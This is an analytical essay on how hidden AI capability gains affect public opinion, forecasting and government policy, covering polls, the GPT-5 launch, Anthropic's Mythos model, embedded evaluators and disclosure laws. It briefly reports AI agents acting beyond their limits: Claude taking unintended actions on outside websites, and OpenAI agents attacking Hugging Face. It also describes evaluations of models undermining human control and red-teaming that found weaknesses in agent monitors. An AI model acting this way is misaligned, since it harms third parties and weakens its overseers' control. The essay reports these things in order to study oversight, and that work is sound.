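Casual use can't explain that miss, because everyone who made it had published at leading AI conferences. Todd's own mistakes, as he describes them, were errors in extending a trend, which someone who ran agents all day could also make. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. The public did miss by more than the experts, as you would expect if exposure helps, but experts also spend more time studying the trends.

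Todd mostly scored benchmarks and revenue, and benchmarks measure the kind of work in which AI has improved fastest. He and most other forecasters also expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he says they were right. A person who cared mainly about the economy, and who thought in 2025 that AI would change it little in the next 18 months, may therefore have been right about that even if they were badly wrong about AI's progress in mathematics.

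Todd has argued since March 2025 that human-level AI could arrive by 2030, so he is not a neutral judge. But other people who expected rapid progress have also published their mistakes. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored the scenario they had helped to write. In February they estimated that progress on its numerical measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised this to about 75%. At that pace, something the scenario expected to take a year takes 16 months. These forecasters, who are immersed in AI, overestimated the pace of progress, but their error was much smaller than expecting in 2054 what happened in 2026.

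### Low expectations and high concern

People can underestimate AI and still worry about it. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll of 2,140 adults in late September, found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, with little difference between the parties. Rutgers found that 59% favoured strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25% favoured minimal regulation to promote innovation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported another September poll, in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

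If ignorance of AI made people complacent, those who know least about it should be the least concerned. Quinnipiac asked people how much they felt they knew about AI, then how they felt about it, and the results give this idea some support.

| How much people feel they know | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned | Very or somewhat excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 50% | 79% | 44% |
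| A good amount | 39% | 83% | 44% |
| Just some | 35% | 83% | 37% |
| Hardly anything | 31% | 70% | 12% |

People who feel they know a great deal are more likely to be *very* concerned. That group has only about 200 people, so its figures could be off by roughly nine points either way, but the difference from the bottom row is too large to be chance. Among people who feel they know hardly anything, 70% are still concerned, so lack of knowledge can't be making most of them complacent. The Rutgers quiz also suggests that the left-hand column measures confidence rather than knowledge. Excitement varies more between the groups than concern does, and people who feel they know little about AI mostly seem to dislike it without seeing its appeal.

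Americans have become more pessimistic about AI as more of them use it. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who used AI to research topics they were curious about rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, while the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had cooled this year after two years of improvement, especially among young adults, who use AI more than older adults do. These polls don't show that using AI causes the worry. People were also reading about job losses, and 81% of the youngest adults in Quinnipiac's poll expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

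The evidence on the heaviest users is mixed. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), based on more than 10,000 Americans, found that the most frequent users had highly positive opinions of AI but were a relatively small group. By the summer of 2026, 27% of adults were using AI every day, and Rutgers found that 48% of these daily users were worried about it, compared with half of all adults. These findings are compatible, since a person can like a tool and still worry about where it is leading. The early enthusiasts may also have been joined by people who have to use AI at work, as nearly a third of workers told Rutgers that their job required it.

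A hidden gain could still change which dangers people want the government to address. When Civiqs asked people why they thought AI was unsafe, the main reasons were that it gets things wrong, bad actors can misuse it, and there is too little control over it. Someone who worries about wrong answers thinks AI is too weak for the jobs it is given, while someone who worries about misuse may think it is dangerously strong. Both may tell a pollster they want strict regulation, but they would probably favor different laws.

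Doubts about AI's abilities can lead people to demand more oversight, as in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. The writer had lost faith that it was coming, but still wanted Congress to act and to treat exaggerated claims about AI like any other claims that can move markets. The piece also argues that if the sceptics are wrong, a company that can't manage a product launch shouldn't be trusted with AGI. But a law against misleading investors would do little about a model that can break into a company's network.

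The groups that use AI least do not always want the least government involvement in it. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, voters aged 65 and over preferred that Congress take control of AI development, while younger voters, who were far more likely to use AI every month, thought the industry should monitor its own products. The generations differ in many other ways, so this split may have nothing to do with AI use. Still, it is the opposite of what you would expect if unfamiliarity with AI were the main obstacle to regulating it.

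### GPT-5 and the White House

OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 is the best test of whether a disappointing product can mislead a government. According to *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, the software that chose which version of the model answered each request was broken, usage limits were tight, and many people disliked the model's new manner. OpenAI had also led people to expect that a whole new number meant a much bigger model, but GPT-5 was a refinement of earlier models. Within a week, many commentators were saying that AI was approaching its limits.

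Two days after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". In those narratives, he argued, one model would start improving itself, leave the others behind and quickly become superintelligent. Instead, he wrote, the best models were scoring about the same on benchmarks, and companies kept overtaking one another. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes his conclusion that five American companies were competing vigorously and that nobody had a monopoly. He added that models still couldn't set their own goals and people had to prompt them heavily and check their output. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

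METR's data showed no slowdown at the time. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, exactly on the existing exponential trend, as Transformer pointed out. In November, METR put OpenAI's next coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to nearly six hours, and again found that the improvement was on trend. The following February, it estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, about five times GPT-5's time horizon, so anyone who had taken the reaction to GPT-5 as a sign that progress was ending would have been wrong within six months.

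But Sacks didn't quite make that mistake. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces more of his post, including the line "None of this is to gainsay the progress." He was arguing against a sudden leap by a single company, which is compatible with a steady trend shared by several. He also had good reason to be calm about the models of the time. METR itself had concluded that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to let AI automate AI research or escape human control. In the week after Sacks's post, it also reported that agents often wrote working code that nobody could use without further changes.

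Krishnan's claim is harder to defend, because one model that fits a steep trend can't disprove a prediction about where the trend leads. The claim would be fair if "imminent" meant within a few months.

There is also little sign that either man's views came from using GPT-5. Sacks's argument, as Axios reports it, is about benchmarks and competition, and he could have made it without using ChatGPT. The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July, before GPT-5 launched, so its general approach can't have been a reaction to the model. Transformer also covered a major deal from the same period that let Nvidia and AMD sell AI chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue. White House technology staff reportedly never vetted it. If so, their beliefs about the pace of AI had little effect on the deal.

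Transformer predicted that policymakers would pick up the idea of a slowdown and that preparing for powerful AI would seem less urgent. The prediction is plausible, and officials who already wanted fewer rules would have found the idea convenient. But Transformer didn't identify a decision that had changed because of this idea.

### Who believed the warning about Mythos?

In April 2026, Anthropic declared Claude Mythos too dangerous to release because of its hacking skills. People had to decide what to believe about a model that very few of them could use.

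Some writers thought that Anthropic was asking for too much trust. In *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (2026), a post on his blog On my Om, the technology journalist Om Malik notes that the Greeks contrasted *logos*, a claim people can question, with *mythos*, a story they accept without checking. He thought the model's name, Mythos, amounted to an instruction to accept what Anthropic said about it. From the security field, Computer Weekly's *The truth about Claude Mythos is less dramatic than it seems* also played down the alarm.

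Most of Malik's readers had no way to test the model, so his complaint was reasonable for them. But by the time he published it in June, Anthropic's word was no longer the only evidence. AISI, which is part of the UK government and sells no AI models, had published its own strong results for Mythos Preview in May. The sceptics had a stronger case about what would follow from those abilities, because AISI's simulated networks had no defenders.

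The announcement may have been good marketing, but that doesn't settle whether it was true. A company gains attention, and perhaps customers, by saying its product is too powerful to sell, but it also loses the money it would have made by selling it. Motives like these are a good reason to want independent tests, but they aren't evidence of how well a model hacks.

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June let people judge part of the claim for themselves. Willison calls Fable 5 "a defanged Mythos" because its safeguards blocked security work. Using it for ordinary programming soon convinced him that it was a big advance, but he still couldn't try the security ability that Anthropic had warned about.

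### When the government acted on what users hadn't seen

Three days after the release, the US government placed Fable 5 under export controls, which Willison says effectively banned it. Customers didn't get it back until 1 July. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) traces the six months from a 19,000-word essay of warnings to the White House's shutdown of the company's own product.

This is the strongest evidence against the idea that hidden gains leave governments unaware. If officials were worried about hacking, they probably didn't learn about it by using Fable 5, which refused that kind of work. They had better sources, including Anthropic's announcement, published tests of Mythos, and whatever the company and government experts told them in private. They would have learned nothing useful either way from a chatbot's mistakes or a week of dull answers to everyday questions.

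The ban doesn't show that officials judged the danger correctly. They allowed the model back within a month, perhaps because Anthropic had satisfied their concerns or because the ban had been a mistake. It also doesn't show that they had noticed the danger early. Anthropic had announced Mythos two months before, and the government used these controls only once a version of it was on sale.

Hidden gains also left most voters unable to tell whether the ban was prudent or absurd. They had never seen the unrestricted model at work and had had at most three days to try the restricted one. Depending on whether they trusted the government, they could assume that it knew something or that it was punishing a company it disliked. In an AP-NORC poll that September, only 31% of Americans approved of how Trump was handling AI, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job with it, which suggests that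 many would have been suspicious.

### How hidden gains become news

People can hear about what a model has done without using it. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The newsletter Understanding AI ran the headline "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", and readers learned more about the frontier from it than they would have from a month of asking a model for recipes. Developers have also disclosed security incidents involving their models. Anthropic says in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that it briefed the White House on cases in which Claude took actions it shouldn't have on outside websites, including some run by government agencies.

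All the polls described above were taken before the Riemann proof, so they can't show whether it changed anyone's mind. It may have changed fewer minds than its importance would suggest. To someone who hasn't thought about mathematics since school, a machine that proves theorems may sound like a better calculator, and the news gives little idea of whether the same model could do their job or attack their bank. Other readers could overestimate the model by assuming that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis must be reliable at everything.

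### Do officials learn by using AI?

People often say that releasing AI models to the public shapes the debate about AI. In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Congress that releasing models gradually had brought people into the debate more effectively than if they had not "had firsthand experience with these tools". Transformer agreed, and argued that the debate over regulation would have been very different without a series of increasingly impressive models. This may well be right, but it is an assertion, and Altman had an obvious interest in making it. The models also led to news stories, expert testimony and lobbying, any of which could have influenced legislators who had never used the models.

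Lack of access to AI is probably not the main obstacle. In August 2025, Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the US government for $1. But busy people at the top of organisations may use AI very little even when they have an account. *The AI perception gap* cites a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in which two-thirds of the most senior used AI for at most an hour and a half a week. Executives aren't legislators, and the comparison doesn't cover the staff who write a minister's briefings. If senior officials have similar habits, though, they are casual users.

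More practice with AI wouldn't necessarily help people understand it better. The daily users in the Rutgers survey were more confident but hardly better informed. In the 2025 trial of laboratory novices, the people who had AI came to think less of it. An official who spends an afternoon with a chatbot may likewise come away less impressed, having judged the chatbot accurately without learning what a thousand agents can do in a day.

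A briefing can tell officials about abilities they wouldn't discover in an afternoon of using AI, but they have to trust whoever gives it. Anthropic briefed the White House, so officials received the information, but that doesn't show that they believed it or did anything differently. Researchers could measure the effect on beliefs directly by randomly assigning legislative staff to use a chatbot, watch an agent work through a long job, or read a written briefing, then comparing their estimates of what AI can do with actual test results. Until someone runs a similar experiment, it remains a reasonable guess that officials would make better decisions if they used better AI.

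## What would let outsiders see these gains?

Outsiders would see more of these gains if testers reported results at several token budgets, independent evaluators worked inside AI companies, and the companies published how well their agents do on real work. Disclosure laws and live demonstrations could also help. So far, evaluators with inside access have revealed the most, but readers often have to accept their conclusions without seeing the evidence. None of this information is easy to reduce to a single number, which is why a proposal to limit AI by how well models predict text has had problems.

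### Scores at several budgets

The cheapest remedy is for testers to publish more of what they already know. Once they have paid for runs with a large token budget, they can publish the whole capability curve instead of just the final score at almost no extra cost.

AISI is also trying to define a *minimum informative budget*, the point beyond which more tokens no longer help a model solve harder tasks. Suppose a model solves tasks of up to 4 hours with 10 million tokens, and up to 10 hours with either 50 million or 100 million. A failure at 50 million tokens is then fair evidence that the model can't do the task, while a failure at 10 million may only mean that it ran out of tokens.

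Finding that point means paying for runs that go past it. AISI can afford this for its short security tasks, which cost about $10 a run. But if every attempt cost as much as Epoch AI's 19-day programming run, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $2.6 million. AISI is therefore looking for ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, but it isn't yet clear whether this is possible. Such predictions would be least reliable for a model that behaves unlike earlier ones, which is the kind safety testers most need to catch.

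AISI says that because of these findings, it now tests frontier models at several budgets. Nobody seems to have checked whether ministers make different decisions when they see a curve instead of a single score.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers often got a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may use a model internally long before selling it. Apollo cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose too early in development for a test of the finished model to catch it.

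In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access" and compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI.

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything that bears on safety, so evaluators will see the information and publish their reasoning and conclusions. It started with METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

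Readers learned from METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which relied on this kind of access, that the company's models might already have crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Mowshowitz writes that the assessment led many people to expect powerful AI sooner, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) links it to new calls for regulation. These accounts are the best evidence that any of these remedies changes minds, though nobody measured opinions before and after, and these people already followed AI closely. They also had to trust METR because of Anthropic's redactions.

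Some critics don't trust METR. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

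METR has some protection against pressure. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies give it free access and tokens. By August, METR had also raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It also publicly questioned Anthropic's judgment about the threshold, which a captive evaluator would be unlikely to do. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because although METR could say that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold, only Anthropic could declare that it had.

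### What OpenAI's assessors can look at

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November.

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour |
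| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

All four questions concern how models behave and whether safeguards work. Nobody on the list is assigned to measure what OpenAI's models can do in a week-long run, or how much they speed up the company's research. The programme may therefore reveal little about hidden gains, even if it works as planned.

The terms are also narrower than Altman's promise. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it can't publish results about internal-only models, which are the ones outsiders know least about. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

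Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the rules on what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

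Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what evaluators have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists, since OpenAI set it up voluntarily, but agrees that it falls short of what Altman promised.

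Even on a short visit, outsiders can notice things that a company's own staff have missed. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal agent-monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses. METR reported in October that one of its employees and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI and also found new weaknesses. Both exercises found flaws in monitoring rather than hidden abilities.

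Evaluators have also gained a stronger right to say what they had to leave out. In the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any company could withdraw at any point, and METR mentioned redactions explicitly only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. In its later work at Anthropic, METR could disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. These disclosures help readers see how much they are taking on trust, though they don't replace the missing evidence.

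### Figures on internal use

OpenAI's figures on its own researchers' tasks show outsiders what the heaviest users get from agents. Naam wants Anthropic and other developers to match OpenAI in a "race to the top" on transparency, and says Google has begun to. He calls it irresponsible for Anthropic to say AI will soon double its pace of progress while withholding the evidence.

Figures like these could give people a more accurate view of AI, whether they overrate it from reading benchmark charts or underrate it from casual use.

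A company that already logs what its agents do could report their success rates with modest extra effort, but someone would have to judge whether each task succeeded and how long a person would have needed to do it. Companies would also have to agree on definitions. If one company counts a task as a success after an employee has corrected the agent once and another doesn't, their success rates aren't comparable. An outside evaluator working inside a company could check the figures without publishing the tasks.

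### What the law requires

Companies can stop voluntary disclosure whenever they find it inconvenient. California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. This duty covers models that the public can't buy, but the law exempts the summaries from public-records requests, so officials can learn about gains that remain hidden from the public.

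Companies can use the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting the model on the European market. The code comes closer than SB 53 to dealing with tests that are too short, because it calls for enough computing power for long runs, parallel attempts and repeats. But it doesn't specify how much, and a model that a company never puts on the market could escape the main report. Both texts date from 2025, and these duties may have been amended since.

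Both also depend heavily on the developer's own tests. If a test stops an agent after 2.5 million tokens, a developer that complies with a disclosure law will still give officials a misleading score. Stating the token limit and harness beside every result would take almost no effort, and requiring it would fix an omission that McFadyen and colleagues found in most of the sources they checked.

There is little evidence yet that reports under either system have changed what officials believe.

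### Letting people watch

Officials mostly hear about frontier AI from witnesses. METR's president, Chris Painter, and Apollo Research's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, have both testified to the US Senate. Legislators could also watch an agent at work. Some impressive runs now fit into a working day, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack on AISI's simulated company network. To show legislators a run like that, the developer would have to provide a version of the model without its security safeguards, as it did for AISI's tests.

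A demonstration can easily mislead, because the presenter knows which tasks work and one success is very little evidence of how often an agent succeeds. Visitors would learn more if they chose the task, heard how many earlier attempts had failed, and watched the agent try something it usually gets wrong.

Journalists need less help with access. A news organisation can afford a long run with a single agent, but it may need to hire a programmer to judge the result. There is no good evidence yet on whether watching an agent would change either group's mind.

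### The dispute over perplexity

Regulators and companies could agree on limits more easily if they all measured AI progress the same way. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposes such a measure for *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman then called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards before each step up, as Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

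A language model's *loss* on a text is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Its *perplexity* is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of its training data. GPT-3.5's loss on this test was about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 47%.

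Unlike the tests that miss long-run gains, loss doesn't depend on how many tokens an agent may use, so a tester can't get a falsely low result by stopping a run too early. A company can also measure it before anyone has built a product around the model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but thinks it would make a poor limit on its own. Some of OpenAI's models show why, and the last column gives their scores on AECI, Anthropic's index of overall capability.

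| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, yet scores well below o3. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning after pretraining, which trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering.

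A measure of this kind would also miss what models gain from long runs. When a tester measures loss, the model predicts one token at a time and always sees the correct text up to that point, even if its last prediction was wrong. Its mistakes can't build up as they do in a long job, and it has no chance to find and repair them. Loss also stays the same however people use the model, whether they run one copy or a thousand, for one minute or 14 hours. For example, the experimental harness that more than doubled Opus 4.6's speed-up on Anthropic's kernel task would not have changed the model's loss.

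Kaplan also thinks companies could manipulate the loss figure. A limit would forbid a loss below some value, so a developer near the limit would want its loss to look high. If the test used code, for example, the developer could include less code in pretraining and teach the model to program later, through reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that a cap on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Because each company measures loss on its own code, outsiders can compare how fast the losses fall but not the losses themselves.

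The two positions overlap. By Kaplan's account, Pachocki proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures would capture much of what loss leaves out, but they bring back the problems of budgets, harnesses and self-reports. Loss could still give early warning that a stronger model is coming, and long tests could show what people can do with it.

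### What openness costs

Pachocki admits that publishing OpenAI's loss gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions, saying the information could "accelerate other AI developers". That reason is convenient for Anthropic, but it is also a genuine safety argument. If AI is already improving too fast to control, publishing the methods that speed it up would make it even harder to control.

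The argument for secrecy is much stronger for methods than for results. Knowing how often OpenAI's agents finish their tasks teaches a rival little about how to match them, whereas a description of the training could save it months. Results can still help a rival a little, because a company will put more money into an approach it knows has worked elsewhere. Even so, companies should need a better reason to hide their results than to hide their methods.

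Attackers could benefit too. Anthropic says some of its safety information would be useful to malicious actors, and each outside organisation that holds such information gives them another place to steal it. In two security incidents METR disclosed this year, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it will become a more attractive target as it gains access to more companies' secrets.

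Testing a model without showing the developer the questions can reduce some of these risks. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes ways to do this, including a confidential biosecurity test in which the secure computation took just over a minute. A government could use such a method to check what a model knows about weapons without giving the developer a list of what it considers dangerous.

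Disclosure also achieves little if readers take it for advertising. Independent evaluators help, but they can't remove the suspicion entirely. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled was a safety warning but also good news for prospective investors in a company about to go public. Reported failures are harder to dismiss as marketing. OpenAI gave readers a reason to take its agents' high success rates more seriously by also publishing their low rates on some kinds of work.
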